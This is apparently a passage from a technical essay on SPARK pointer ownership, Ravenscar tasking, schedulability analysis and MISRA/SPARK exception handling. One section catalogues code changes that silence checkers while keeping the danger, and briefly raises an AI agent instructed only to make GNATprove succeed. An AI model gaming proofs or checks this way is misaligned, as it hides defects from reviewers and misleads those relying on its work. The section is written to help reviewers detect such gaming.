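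### How a second pointer breaks a proof

Suppose `X` and `Y` are pointers to integers. In Ada, `X.all` means the integer that `X` points to.

```ada
Y.all := X.all + 1;
pragma Assert (Y.all = X.all + 1);
```

If `X.all` is 10 and the pointers hold different addresses, the assignment sets `Y.all` to 11 and the assertion is true. If they hold the same address, the assignment changes both `X.all` and `Y.all` to 11, and the assertion is false because it compares 11 with 12.

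*Borrowing Safe Pointers from Rust in SPARK* (2018) gives the proof obligation for such an assignment, which in words is:

```text
Assume:  new Y = old Y with its contents replaced by (contents of X) + 1
Prove:   contents of new Y = (contents of X) + 1
```

Any prover can prove this immediately because the formula treats `X` as unchanged, but the proof is valid only if the pointers are not aliased. If they are, anything proved earlier about `X.all`, such as that it is 10, would also have become false, even though no statement had `X` on its left-hand side.

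Verification tools for C and Java generally solve this by including the computer's memory in the formulas, so that the prover considers whether two addresses are equal. This allows aliasing but makes the formulas more complicated. In *Recursive Data Structures in SPARK* (2020), Dross and Kanig, two of SPARK's developers, describe the alternative that SPARK adopted. They restricted pointers, an idea taken from the programming language Rust, so that harmful aliasing cannot occur and the simple formulas remain correct.

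### Moving, borrowing and observing

Under the basic rule, assigning a pointer moves ownership. After `Y := X`, the program may read and change the integer through `Y` but may not read it through `X`. GNATprove reports any such read as an error and points to the line where the move happened. `X` becomes usable again when the program assigns it another pointer. The provers can therefore treat a pointer almost as a variable that is either null or contains a value, and a move as a copy of that value. Copying has the same effect as moving here because the program can no longer access the value through the old name.

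Moves alone are too restrictive for a linked list, in which each cell holds some data and a pointer to the next cell. The following procedure, adapted from an example by Dross and Kanig, sets every element to zero:

```ada
type Cell;
type Cell_Ptr is access Cell;
type Cell is record
   Item : Integer;
   Next : Cell_Ptr;
end record;

procedure Clear (Head : in out Cell_Ptr) is
   Cursor : Cell_Ptr := Head;     --  rejected: this moves the list to Cursor
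begin
   while Cursor /= null loop
      Cursor.Item := 0;
      Cursor := Cursor.Next;      --  the cell just visited has no owner
   end loop;
end Clear;
```

In ordinary Ada this works. In SPARK, the declaration of `Cursor` takes the list away from `Head`, and each step through the loop gives up one more cell. When the procedure ends, it cannot return the list to `Head`, so GNATprove rejects it. The accepted version differs only in the declaration of `Cursor`:

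```ada
procedure Clear (Head : in out Cell_Ptr) is
   Cursor : access Cell := Head;  --  accepted: Cursor borrows the list
begin
   while Cursor /= null loop
      Cursor.Item := 0;
      Cursor := Cursor.Next;
   end loop;
end Clear;
```

Because the declaration uses `access Cell` instead of the named type `Cell_Ptr`, SPARK treats it as a loan. The program may not read or change the list through `Head` until `Cursor` goes out of scope, when ownership of the whole list returns to `Head`. `Cursor` may move further down the list but not to a different list.

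A routine that only reads a list can observe it instead. AdaCore's *Pointer Support, Ownership, and Dynamic Memory Management* gives the example of a search whose loop variable has an `access constant` type. The owner and several observers can read the list at the same time, but no code can change it until the last observer goes out of scope.

Borrowing creates extra work when the programmer wants to prove what a loop did. Suppose `Head` is the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and the borrower `Cursor` has moved to the third cell. GNATprove records that `Head` will consist of 1 and 2 followed by whatever `Cursor` contains at the end of the loan. If the program then writes 42 through `Cursor`, GNATprove can deduce that `Head` has become 1, 2, 42, 4. In a loop, GNATprove cannot determine how far `Cursor` has moved, so the programmer has to describe the relation between `Head` and `Cursor` in a loop invariant.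 Dross and Kanig call such a statement a pledge, because it must hold when the loan ends, whatever the program does through `Cursor` before then. For `Clear`, the pledge is that the elements already visited are zero and the rest are the elements of `Cursor`.

Programmers must also free memory themselves. GNATprove checks that they do not overwrite a pointer, or let it go out of scope, while it still owns allocated memory.

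### What ownership still forbids

SPARK's ownership policy forbids doubly linked lists because each cell points to the next and the previous one, so most cells have two pointers to them. It also forbids any other structure that contains cycles or shared parts that the program can change. Singly linked lists and trees are legal, and programs can freely share data that never changes by using pointers to constants. A program cannot borrow one of two lists depending on a condition, because GNATprove must be able to determine from the program text which list the borrower refers to. A loop also cannot walk through a tree using a stack of places to return to, although a recursive routine can usually do the same job.

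Dross and Kanig found that programmers who run into these limits have to change the algorithm or write the data structure in full Ada. They may not have to write common structures themselves, since AdaCore's SPARK library includes doubly linked lists with contracts. Programmers can also keep the cells in an array and link them by index instead of by pointer. The ownership policy doesn't apply to indexes, so two of them can refer to the same cell, and the programmer may need additional invariants to prove that they don't.

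The evidence that ownership is practical comes mainly from SPARK's developers. Dross and Kanig could not test it on existing programs, because SPARK programs had no pointers and Ada programs had no reason to follow the ownership policy. Instead, they wrote six small examples and proved them free of run-time errors. They judged the effort of describing loans acceptable, but do not report whether ordinary users agreed.

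### Why the subset could grow

SPARK grew partly because its analysis tools improved. The designers rejected generics in 1988 partly because each use needs its own proof. It still does, but GNATprove now analyses each use automatically. Moy compares two versions of Skein, a cryptographic hash function. The 2011 version needed 43 conditions in loop invariants and 23 manual proofs, while the version for the redesigned tools needed one condition and no manual proofs. The comparison covers a single program chosen by the vendor and leaves out the harder features, but the difference is large.

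For code like Skein, users therefore have fewer obligations than before. The new obligations come with the new features, so a team that uses no pointers never has to write a pledge. Several of these features did not require more powerful provers. The Ravenscar profile and the ownership policy each allow a manageable part of a feature that SPARK had previously banned entirely.

SPARK's developers also gave up some of the original aims. In 1988 the designers excluded recursion and dynamic allocation partly because nobody could be sure how much memory a program would need. That problem is still unsolved in general, and GNATprove's guarantees don't cover running out of memory. A team writing a brake controller in current SPARK may therefore want to restore some of the old exclusions. Ada lets it do so in the program text. For example, `pragma Restrictions (No_Allocators)` bans the `new` operation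 that allocates memory.

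## Writing concurrent programs under the Ravenscar profile

The Ravenscar profile is a predefined list of restrictions on tasks, similar in form to `No_Allocators`. The current version has 26 restrictions, plus rules for scheduling and locking, and is defined in the Ada Rapporteur Group's *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*, part of the Ada 2022 reference manual. The profile lets engineers calculate before the program runs whether every task will finish on time.

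### Tasks, priorities and protected objects

Suppose a brake controller has three tasks. `Read_Wheels` reads the wheel sensors every 4 milliseconds, `Control_Brakes` adjusts the brake pressure every 6, and `Log_Data` writes a record every 12. A single processor can run only one task at a time, so each task has a priority, and the processor runs the highest-priority task that is ready. `Read_Wheels` has a higher priority than `Log_Data`, so if it becomes ready while `Log_Data` is running, it takes over immediately and `Log_Data` continues later.

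This can corrupt shared data. `Read_Wheels` might interrupt `Log_Data` halfway through copying the four wheel speeds, leaving it with two old values and two new ones. The tasks therefore exchange the speeds through a protected object:

```ada
protected Wheel_Speeds with Priority => 12 is
   procedure Put (S : in Speeds);
   function Get return Speeds;
private
   Current : Speeds := (others => 0);
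end Wheel_Speeds;

task Read_Wheels with Priority => 12;

task body Read_Wheels is
   Next : Time := Clock;
begin
   loop
      Wheel_Speeds.Put (Read_Sensors);
      Next := Next + Milliseconds (4);
      delay until Next;
   end loop;
end Read_Wheels;
```

A protected object can also use an entry to make a task wait for an event. An entry is an operation with a condition called a barrier. A task that calls the entry waits until another task or an interrupt handler makes the barrier true.

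### Why full Ada tasking resists analysis

Full Ada offers many more ways for tasks to interact. In a rendezvous, one task calls another directly, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. A `select` statement lets a task wait for several possible calls and take whichever comes first, or give up after a time limit. A task can also abort another task, move a waiting caller to a different queue, create new tasks, or change priorities while the program runs.

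Each of these makes it harder to determine how long a task might wait. If five tasks can queue for the same entry, the delay for the last one depends on which tasks are ahead of it and how long each takes. If the program creates tasks as it runs, an analyst may not know how many there are. Support for `abort` also makes compiled programs larger and slower, even if they never use it, according to AdaCore's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021).

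*Real-Time Parallel Programming* (2023) recounts a consensus by the late 1990s that Ada's concurrency features were comprehensive but too complex for critical systems. Researchers had also worked out how to check whether tasks with fixed priorities would meet their deadlines. At the 1997 Ravenscar workshop, two position papers led to a long discussion of which tasking features to keep, and by the end the participants had defined the profile almost as it is today. Its formal wording dates from 2002, but it entered the published Ada standard only with the 2005 revision.

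### What each restriction makes possible

Burns and colleagues explain the reason for each restriction. The main ones are:

| Restriction | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of tasks that never end | Timing analysis can cover every task; the number of task stacks is known in advance |
| Fixed priorities | The source code shows which tasks can interrupt which |
| No `select` statements or direct calls between tasks | Tasks synchronise only through operations with predictable timing |
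| One entry per protected object | Two entries can never open at once, so there is no choice between them |
| One waiting task per entry | No queues, so waiting time doesn't depend on other callers |
| Barrier must be a single Boolean variable or a constant | Evaluating it takes a fixed time and cannot change anything |
| `delay until` a set time, not `delay` for a duration | Tasks start at predictable times |
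| Ceiling locking | No deadlock over protected objects; a limit on blocking |

The restriction on delays prevents a subtle error. Suppose a task calculates that it should sleep for 3 milliseconds, but a more urgent task interrupts it for 1 millisecond before it goes to sleep. It then wakes 1 millisecond late. With `delay until`, the interruption does not change the wake-up time.

Ceiling locking gives every protected object a priority, called its ceiling, which must be at least as high as the priority of any task that uses the object. A task runs at the ceiling priority while it is inside the object. If `Read_Wheels`, `Control_Brakes` and `Log_Data` have priorities 12, 11 and 10, then `Log_Data` rises to priority 12 when it calls `Wheel_Speeds.Get`, and neither of the other tasks can preempt it until it has finished copying.

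This avoids the priority inversion in which `Control_Brakes` keeps `Log_Data` from finishing while `Read_Wheels` waits for the object. It also prevents deadlock, because two tasks can never each hold an object that the other needs. A task may not suspend itself inside a protected object, and on a single processor no other task that uses the object can run until the first task leaves.

However, `Log_Data` briefly delays both more urgent tasks, even if one of them never uses the object. Programmers should keep protected operations short and set the ceiling no higher than necessary. The default ceiling is the highest ordinary priority, which is safe but can delay tasks that never use the object.

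### What the compiler does not catch

Some violations may show up only when the program runs. Ada raises an exception if a task calls an entry on which another task is already waiting, or calls a protected object whose ceiling is lower than the task's own priority. Projects can rule out both errors beforehand with stricter coding rules, such as allowing only one task to call each entry and requiring that the source code always identify the object being called.

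The profile does not require compilers to detect tasks that share an ordinary, unprotected variable. It also lets a task start before the program has finished initializing its data, unless the programmer adds `pragma Partition_Elaboration_Policy (Sequential)`, which is not part of the profile. Tasks are not supposed to end, but an unhandled exception can end one silently while the others keep running. Plaintiffs' experts alleged a similar danger in Toyota's throttle software, that a single task could stop running.

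A Ravenscar program therefore needs other checks. The current version of SPARK has accepted Ravenscar tasks since 2016 and can supply several of these checks. AdaCore lists deadlocks and data races (unprotected access to shared data) among the errors that SPARK's analysis rules out. Proving that a program has no run-time errors also removes the most likely cause of a task terminating silently.

### Calculating response times

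Even a program without deadlocks or data races can miss its deadlines. Response-time analysis calculates the longest time, R, that a task can take from the moment it should start until it finishes:

```text
R = C + B + sum over higher-priority tasks j of ceil(R / Tj) × Cj
```

C is the task's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take with the processor to itself. B is its blocking time, the longest it may have to wait for a lower-priority task inside a protected object. T is the time between starts, and `ceil` rounds up to a whole number, so `ceil(R / Tj)` is the number of times task j can start before the task under analysis finishes.

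R is on both sides of the equation, so engineers solve it by iteration. They start with R equal to C, calculate the right-hand side, and use the result as the new R. They stop when R no longer changes, or when it exceeds the deadline, in which case the task may finish too late.

For the brake controller, let each task's deadline be its next start, and let no operation on `Wheel_Speeds` take longer than 1 millisecond. All times are in milliseconds:

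| Task | C | T | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Read_Wheels` | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| `Control_Brakes` | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| `Log_Data` | 3 | 12 | 0 | 10 |

`Read_Wheels` has no higher-priority tasks, so R is 1 + 1 = 2. For `Control_Brakes`, starting from R = 2, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. `Read_Wheels` still starts only once in 4 milliseconds, so the next round also gives 4. `Log_Data` has no blocking time because there is no task below it, but it takes more rounds:

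| R so far | Starts of `Read_Wheels` | Starts of `Control_Brakes` | New R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 9 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 10 |

All three tasks meet their deadlines. If they all start at time 0, `Log_Data` runs only from 3 to 4, 5 to 6 and 9 to 10.

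There is a quicker test, which adds up the share of the processor that each task needs, C / T. If tasks with shorter periods have higher priorities and there is no blocking, n tasks will always meet their deadlines as long as the total is at most n × (2^(1/n) − 1). For three tasks this limit is about 0.78, and for very many it approaches 0.69. The brake controller's total is 0.83, so it fails the quick test although it meets every deadline. (Burns and colleagues call the test "necessary but not sufficient", but their own explanation shows that it is sufficient and not necessary.)

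Engineers also have to choose each task's priority. When no task's deadline is later than its next start, giving higher priority to tasks with shorter deadlines works as well as any other fixed order. A designer may still move a critical task up this order, because low-priority tasks are delayed first when something takes longer than expected. Response-time analysis can check whether the tasks meet their deadlines under either order.

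### Worst-case execution times and multicore processors

The analysis is reliable only if its input numbers are accurate. If `Read_Wheels` needed 2 milliseconds, the calculation for `Control_Brakes` would reach 7 milliseconds, past its deadline of 6. The simple equation also leaves out the time for switching between tasks and handling interrupts, which a real project has to add. For a task that responds to events, T is the shortest possible time between two events, so the developers have to establish that limit or make the program enforce it.

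Engineers obtain C by measurement, by analysing the compiled program, or both. Measurement can miss the slowest case, just as testing can miss a fault. Analysis is difficult because how long an instruction takes on a modern processor depends on what ran before it, for example on whether the data it needs is already in the cache, a small, fast memory. A Ravenscar run-time system can measure how long tasks have run, but the profile excludes Ada's timers for triggering a response when a task exceeds its C.

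Multicore processors make a task's worst-case execution time, C, much harder to establish. Programs on different cores compete for caches, memory and the connections between them, so a task can slow down because of work on another core. *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* points out that the scheduling algorithm does not control this interference. The US and European aviation regulators warn in their guidance, FAA's *AC 20-193* (2024) and EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022), that it could leave safety-critical software without enough time to finish.

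On a multicore processor, the Ravenscar profile runs all tasks on one core unless the programmer assigns them to others. Tasks cannot move between cores while the program runs, so engineers can analyse the priorities on each core separately. But the Ada Rapporteur Group cautions that many guarantees of single-processor scheduling no longer apply. For example, under ceiling locking, raising the priority of `Log_Data` keeps other tasks on its own core out of `Wheel_Speeds` but does not stop a task on another core. The run-time system then needs a real lock, and the analysis has to include the time spent waiting for it.

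Researchers are still working on how to bound interference between cores. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) estimates how much tasks on other cores can add to the execution time of benchmark programs such as binary search. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) notes that existing methods often use measurement or very cautious assumptions. It proves a bound for one restricted design, but a team could use that bound only after showing separately that their processor meets the paper's conditions. A claim that a multicore Ravenscar program meets its deadlines therefore depends heavily on evidence about the particular chip.

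### What engineers found too tight

Six European companies tried the profile for the European Space Agency (ESA), using programs from earlier space projects. All six found it a good match for typical space software, de la Puente writes in *Status and Future of the Ravenscar Profile*, a report of a September 2003 workshop session. They all needed timeouts, which let a task stop waiting if an event doesn't happen in time. Most had trouble with them because the profile bans `select` statements, the usual way to write timeouts.

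Burns and colleagues give a workaround that replaces a seven-line `select` statement with an extra task and an extra protected object. The extra task sleeps until the time limit and then releases the waiting task, and the protected object passes it the limit. This can release a task too early if the program reuses the workaround before the previous limit has passed. Suppose a task waits with a limit of 100 milliseconds, the event arrives after 20, and the task starts waiting again at 30 with a new limit of 130. The extra task still wakes at 100, finds a task waiting and releases it 30 milliseconds early. To prevent this, a programmer would have to add a way to recognise a limit left over from an earlier wait.

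Buffers are also awkward, because tasks must wait to add an item when the buffer is full and to remove one when it is empty. The natural design has two entries, but under Ravenscar the programmer needs a protected object for the data and two separate signalling objects for the waiting. AdaCore observes that such workarounds move complexity from the run-time system into the application, where developers have to analyse it, which at some point defeats the purpose of the profile.

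Some timing tools need tighter rules than Ravenscar's. The designers of the software for GOCE, an ESA satellite, allowed each task to wait at only one point in its code. Holsti and Långbacka (2003), in *Impact of a Restricted Tasking Profile*, report that the main difficulty was input and output, because programmers could no longer write a procedure that sends a request to a device and waits for the answer, and then call it wherever a task needed it.

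### The Jorvik profile

AdaCore introduced a more relaxed profile in 2016, and Ada 2022 adopted it under the name Jorvik. It drops six of Ravenscar's restrictions and loosens a seventh, so every Ravenscar program also satisfies Jorvik. Protected objects can have several entries, and several tasks can wait at each. Barriers can contain simple expressions such as `Count > 0`, so the buffer with two entries becomes legal. Programs can also use `delay` to wait for a given duration, which is useful for a relay that must not switch too often.

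Jorvik still bans `select` statements, so it does not solve the problem with timeouts that most of ESA's evaluators reported.

In *A New Profile Based on Ravenscar*, Rogers, Ruiz and colleagues (2017) measured the overhead of the additional freedom by running the same Ravenscar benchmarks on both run-time systems. A call to an entry took 54% longer if the barrier was open and 25% longer if it was closed. They consider this acceptable because the times are still very short.

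The effect on response times may matter more. Before a task leaves a protected object, it carries out any entry calls that have become possible for waiting tasks. If an object has two entries, each taking 0.1 milliseconds, and three tasks can wait at each, the blocking time may have to include 0.6 milliseconds for these calls. Programmers can limit each queue's length, so the analysis still works, but its results are less favourable. AdaCore recommends Ravenscar for software that needs certification or formal safety analysis, and Jorvik for other real-time and embedded programs. ISO's *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2025) also presents Ravenscar as suitable up to the highest levels of integrity.

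### Documented use

Most of the named examples are space projects. De la Puente's report mentions the European Robot Arm and the Mars lander Beagle 2, which was still on its way to Mars at the time. Beagle 2 never made contact from the surface, so there is no record of its software working there.

UPMSat-2, a 50-kilogram satellite built at the Technical University of Madrid, is better documented. Its developers used Ada with the Ravenscar restrictions, and it went into orbit in September 2020, according to *UPMSat-2 Micro-satellite* (2021). In AdaCore's *Using Ada for a Spanish Satellite Project* (2019), the software team's leader, Juan Zamorano, says the on-board software has over 38,000 lines. His team included students with no experience of Ada or real-time programming. He found they learned the language easily but had more difficulty with the ideas behind concurrency and scheduling.

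The evidence for aircraft and trains is weaker. In 2003 Aonix, a compiler vendor, told the workshop that customers were using the profile in aeronautics, space and ground transport, but the session report does not name them. AdaCore recommends subsets such as Ravenscar for railway software at the higher integrity levels, but this does not show that railway projects have used them.

Workshop participants also heard about faults in a small run-time system written for Ravenscar programs. Most could occur only if an application bypassed Ada's tasking features and called the run-time system directly, as a C program might. A project that mixes Ada and C should therefore check which run-time functions its C code can call.

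## Granting exceptions, and finding code that obeys a rule but defeats its purpose

Not every project can obey every MISRA rule or prove every SPARK check, so both MISRA C and SPARK provide ways to exempt code from a rule or proof. These exemptions leave a record that a reviewer can find. A programmer can also rewrite code so that the warning disappears but the danger remains, and that usually leaves no record. Satisfying the letter of a check but not its purpose is called specification gaming.

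### Deviations and permits

MISRA requires a deviation record to identify the guideline, when breaking it is acceptable, the reason, the technical background, and any precautions or risk assessment. The supplier must also be able to locate every violation the record covers, for example by a tag in the code.

MISRA accepts only four reasons for violating a rule. The violation may improve some other quality of the code, such as its speed, as long as safety and security do not suffer. It may be necessary to access hardware. The other two reasons apply to code from outside the project, which may conflict with the project's own code or may never have followed MISRA C. Convenience is not an acceptable reason, and programmers must write compliant code if they reasonably can.

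A "designated technical authority" must consent to each deviation, and the supplier and customer agree on the process. In MISRA's example, the software team leader raised the deviation and the engineering director approved it four weeks later. Approvers need to know MISRA C well, because an exception to one guideline can remove the protection another provides. *A Rationale-Based Classification* sorts the guidelines by purpose, partly to help teams decide whether to comply or deviate.

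Many deviations follow the same few patterns. A deviation permit describes such a pattern once, with its conditions, and individual records can then refer to it. MISRA publishes permits for C, particularly for hardware access and automatically generated code, and lets any customer or supplier write their own. A cautious customer can choose to accept only deviations covered by permits agreed at the start of the project.

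MISRA's example record shows that complete paperwork can still be wrong. It covers the 16-bit multiplication described earlier, which can overflow. The record explains at length why the faster code is necessary. Slow code might cause the vehicle to miss its emissions target, at a cost of over $10 million, and the record rejects four alternatives, such as a different processor. But the risk assessment is a single sentence saying that breaking the rule has no consequences. The matching permit has five conditions, but none of them limits the two numbers being multiplied. The comment in the code also cites the deviation as R_00102 instead of D_00102, so a search for the record's number would miss it.

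Libraries, device drivers and older programs need deviations too, even if the project cannot change them. MISRA treats whether such code is safe enough and whether it follows MISRA C as separate questions, since neither guarantees the other. The compiler's standard library is exempt. If a vendor supplies only compiled code, the customer may have to rely on the vendor's statement of compliance or analyse the compiled code.

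### Exceptions in SPARK

SPARK has several escape hatches, which differ mainly in how much they remove from the proof.

| Escape hatch | Effect | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| `pragma Annotate` | Marks a message as justified | GNATprove still assumes that the check succeeds |
| `pragma Assume` | Gives the provers a fact without proof | A false fact can make many later checks provable |
| `Skip_Proof` | Limits a routine to flow analysis | Run-time errors and broken contracts go unnoticed |
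| `SPARK_Mode => Off` | Excludes code from analysis | SPARK callers still rely on its contracts |

An annotation goes directly after the code that caused the message:

```ada
Speed := Distance / Elapsed;
pragma Annotate (GNATprove, False_Positive, "divide by zero",
                 "the timer never returns less than 1");
```

The programmer writes `False_Positive` if the check cannot fail, or `Intentional` if it can fail but the failure is not a bug. GNATprove treats both alike, and it does not evaluate the reason given in the last argument. In a similar example in AdaCore's manual, the reason is just "reviewed by John Smith", which does not explain why the divisor cannot be zero. An annotation placed after an `if` statement or a loop covers the whole block, so it may justify messages that nobody has considered. Moy explains that GNATprove issues a warning if the code or tool changes and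 an annotation no longer matches any message.

`pragma Assume` is meant for facts about the outside world. AdaCore's example is a clock counter that can't overflow because the device never runs long enough. For a single run-time check, AdaCore prefers an annotation, because an assumption can affect many proofs. According to AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas*, a program compiled with assertion checks raises an error if an assumption is false. Without those checks, only inspection can reveal the mistake.

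NVIDIA's published SPARK process for car software includes detailed rules on exceptions. *Unit Implementation* requires programmers to try to complete the proof first, for example by adding invariants or simplifying the code. Each annotation or assumption then needs a unique identifier and a justification. For code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, a comment must explain why SPARK was not possible, and the compiler must keep run-time checks on. Programmers may disable a particular check, but at the two strictest levels of ISO 26262 they have to replace it by hand.

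Reviewers search the code for exceptions themselves rather than relying on the programmer's list. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* tells them to look for each kind of pragma and for code outside SPARK, much as a Rust reviewer would search for `unsafe`. They must be convinced that the message does not indicate a bug and that there was no straightforward way to avoid the exception. NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* also require each piece of code to have at least one reviewer who did not write it.

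### Code that passes the check and defeats its purpose

The simplest way to satisfy Rule 9.1, against reading unset variables, is to add a zero:

```c
uint16_t speed;           /* before: a checker may report Rule 9.1 */
update(&speed);

uint16_t speed = 0U;      /* after: no report */
update(&speed);
```

In the earlier `current_speed` example, the zero would make a car with an unready sensor appear to be standing still. In the equivalent SPARK code, GNATprove can warn that an initialization has no effect. If the warning appears, the program never uses the zero and the programmer can delete it. If not, the zero may reach later code, and a reviewer should ask what it would mean there. AdaCore's manual shows how to suppress this warning when a coding standard requires every variable to have an initial value, but suppressing it throughout a project makes the harmless and dangerous cases look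 the same. In C, a test with the sensor switched off would reveal the problem.

A cast to `void` satisfies Rule 17.7, on using returned values, even if the value reports an error:

```c
set_pressure(target);          /* before: violates Rule 17.7 */

(void)set_pressure(target);    /* after: complies with Rule 17.7 */
```

If `set_pressure` returns false when the valve is stuck, both versions ignore the failure. The second still violates Directive 4.7, which requires code to test returned error information, but a tool can report this only if it can identify the returned value as an error indicator. A team can list the functions that return errors and search for calls to them that are cast to `void`. NVIDIA's rules for Ada code outside SPARK allow a programmer to discard a result explicitly, but also require the caller to handle every documented error.

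The rule that a function should have only one exit can lead programmers to add flags:

```c
/* before: three exits */
if (!sensor_ok()) { return SENSOR_FAULT; }
if (!valve_ok())  { return VALVE_FAULT; }
open_valve();
return OK;

/* after: one exit */
status_t result = OK;
if (!sensor_ok()) { result = SENSOR_FAULT; }
if (result == OK) {
    if (!valve_ok()) { result = VALVE_FAULT; }
}
if (result == OK) { open_valve(); }
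return result;
```

Both versions do the same thing, but the second has four tests instead of two. An analyser that ignores the values of variables finds twelve paths through it, only three of which can occur. If somebody later adds a step and forgets to test `result`, that step will run even after a failure. Tools that count branches can flag such functions, and reviewers can look for variables whose only purpose is to skip later statements. A team that does not have to follow the rule can keep the early returns.

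In SPARK, replacing pointers with array indexes avoids the ownership policy:

```ada
--  before: Reading is a pointer
Free (Reading);
Speed := Reading.Value;           --  GNATprove reports a null pointer

--  after: Reading is an index
Release (Reading);
Speed := Pool (Reading).Value;    --  GNATprove reports nothing
```

Freeing a pointer sets it to null, so GNATprove detects any attempt to dereference it afterwards. But an array index is still within bounds after the program has released its slot. If the program uses that index again, it reads whatever the slot contains, which may by now be the speed of a different wheel. A precondition that the slot is in use would catch some of these errors, but not those where the program has already reused the slot. When an array has its own routines for allocating and releasing elements, reviewers should ask what prevents the program from using an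 old index. One remedy is to give each slot a counter that changes with every reuse, and to store the expected count with the index.

A strong precondition can make every check in a routine provable by moving the problem to the caller:

```ada
--  before: GNATprove reports a possible division by zero
function Average (Sum, Count : Natural) return Natural is
  (Sum / Count);

--  after: GNATprove proves every check in the function
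function Average (Sum, Count : Natural) return Natural is
  (Sum / Count)
with Pre => Count > 0;
```

Adding the precondition is good practice if the callers can guarantee that `Count` is positive. But suppose `Count` is the number of working wheel sensors. Somebody has to decide what the brakes should do when it is zero, and adding the precondition only postpones that decision. GNATprove then reports the problem in the caller, where a programmer can add the same precondition. This can continue until the caller is a C program, which GNATprove does not analyse. NVIDIA allows a stronger precondition only if all callers should still satisfy it. A reviewer can follow the precondition up to the last SPARK routine and check what happens there. Tests with contract checks enabled can catch C callers that violate it.

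An extreme case is a precondition that no call can satisfy. GNATprove's optional check for these takes about one second per condition.

A weak postcondition has the opposite problem, since it promises callers too little:

```ada
--  before
procedure Sort (A : in out Int_Array) with
  Post => Sorted (A) and Same_Elements (A, A'Old);

--  after
procedure Sort (A : in out Int_Array) with
  Post => Sorted (A);
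```

The second contract looks reasonable, but a procedure that sets every element to zero would satisfy it. To find such gaps, a reviewer can think of the simplest code that would meet the contract, or write that code and run GNATprove on it. If a SPARK caller needs the missing property for a proof, that proof will fail. Otherwise, the only safeguard is to compare the contract with the requirements. NVIDIA requires a plain-language comment before each formal requirement and has reviewers check the requirements for completeness.

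It also helps if the person who writes the code cannot change the contract. For the most critical aircraft software, AdaCore suggests that one engineer write the contracts and another write the code and prove it. The same separation would be useful with an AI agent whose only instruction is to make GNATprove succeed.

### Xen's published deviations

Xen, an open-source hypervisor, runs several operating systems on one computer. Its developers publish their MISRA deviations, which is unusual. Xen Project's *MISRA C rules for Xen* permits documented deviations and states that the existing code does not fully comply. Stabellini (2022) submitted a patch that would have adopted the rules without mentioning exceptions. In the discussion, one developer pointed out that the project would then have to remove some code for which a violation was the best option. Priore (2021) had recommended that the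 project use MISRA's permits as a framework for writing its own deviations.

The reasons in Xen Project's *MISRA C deviations for Xen* vary in quality:

| Rule | Requirement | Xen's reason for deviating |
|---|---|---|
| 17.7 | Use returned values | Some functions, such as the one that copies memory, only return one of their arguments |
| 9.5 | State an array's size in certain initializations | Programmers are more likely to make a mistake by stating the size than by omitting it |
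| 2.2 | No dead code | Nobody can generally prove compliance; reviews and timing tests limit the risk |
| 14.2 | Write `for` loops in a restricted form | The restrictions outweigh the presumed benefit to reviewers |
| 13.5 | No side effects to the right of `&&` or `\|\|` | All developers know that C may skip the right-hand side |

The deviation from Rule 17.7 is good because it names the functions and anyone can check that the reason is true. For Rule 2.2, Xen cites Bagnara and colleagues' proof that full checking is impossible, and does roughly what they predicted users would do.

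Xen's reason for deviating from Rule 13.5 is weaker. Even programmers who know that C may skip part of a condition can miss a case where it does, and the deviation also covers future contributors. Xen marks Rules 2.2, 13.5 and 14.2 as "disapplied" in its checker, although all three are required rather than advisory. This isn't misleading, because Xen does not claim full compliance, but a supplier that did the same could not claim that its code complies with MISRA C.

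Xen also uses exceptions to improve old code gradually. In a `switch` statement, execution can continue from one branch into the next if the first has no `break`. Xen accepts existing comments that mark this as deliberate, but new code must use the keyword `fallthrough`. For now, Xen exempts some files from all the rules, including several that decompress data.

### 2.6 million findings in Linux

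Linux was not written to MISRA rules, but several companies want to use it in safety-related products. *Taming the Violation Tsunami* (Gurvitz, Singha and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's attempt to deal with the resulting violations. The team presented it at a June workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety applications. They ran Coverity on Linux 6.17 in a standard configuration for desktop and server processors, and it reported 2,648,405 MISRA findings in 2,354,139 lines, more than one per line.

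Earlier projects had checked only part of the code, chosen rules with few violations, or treated areas with many violations as risky. Gurvitz and colleagues consider raw counts meaningless because most violations pose no risk. They use AI to sort the violations into three groups. A violation is "deviated" if the code contains proof that it cannot cause a failure, a "potential issue" if there is no such proof, and "unknown" if the AI cannot reach a conclusion. Engineers can then review the deviations. For potential issues, they can fix the code, test it, or restrict how a product may use Linux. Gurvitz and colleagues also plan to have AI write tests that show when a potential issue is a real bug.

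One permit covers 7,917 violations of Rule 17.7, all of them calls that ignore the result of `_printk`, the function that writes log messages. Ordinary text matching finds them, so no AI has to examine them individually. The permit is reasonable as long as no safety function depends on a log message, and it should include that condition.

Permits and similar shortcuts save a lot of computation. For Rule 9.1, AI needed 31 minutes and 1,749 queries to examine 584 violations. At that rate, all 2.6 million findings would take about 98 days on the same machine. For a rule on duplicate declarations, 12,010 violations took only three queries and 35 seconds, not counting the work of writing the deviation records.

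The examples show why each ignored return value has to be judged separately. In one case, the program reads a hardware register only because reading it clears old errors, so the value does not matter. In another, the kernel does not check whether it has scheduled the work that handles disk timeouts. If that work never runs, timeouts stop being handled. One proposed remedy is to require every product to monitor its disk operations with watchdogs. Like a strong precondition, this leaves the problem to someone else, who has to know about it.

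Gurvitz and colleagues also found a security flaw behind an ignored return value, in the function `memcpy_sglist`. With shorter names, the code is roughly:

```c
start_walk(&walk);                 /* can fail, but returns an error */
do {
    if (walk.src != walk.dst) {
        memcpy(walk.dst, walk.src, walk.nbytes);
    }
    continue_walk(&walk);
} while (walk.nbytes != 0);
```

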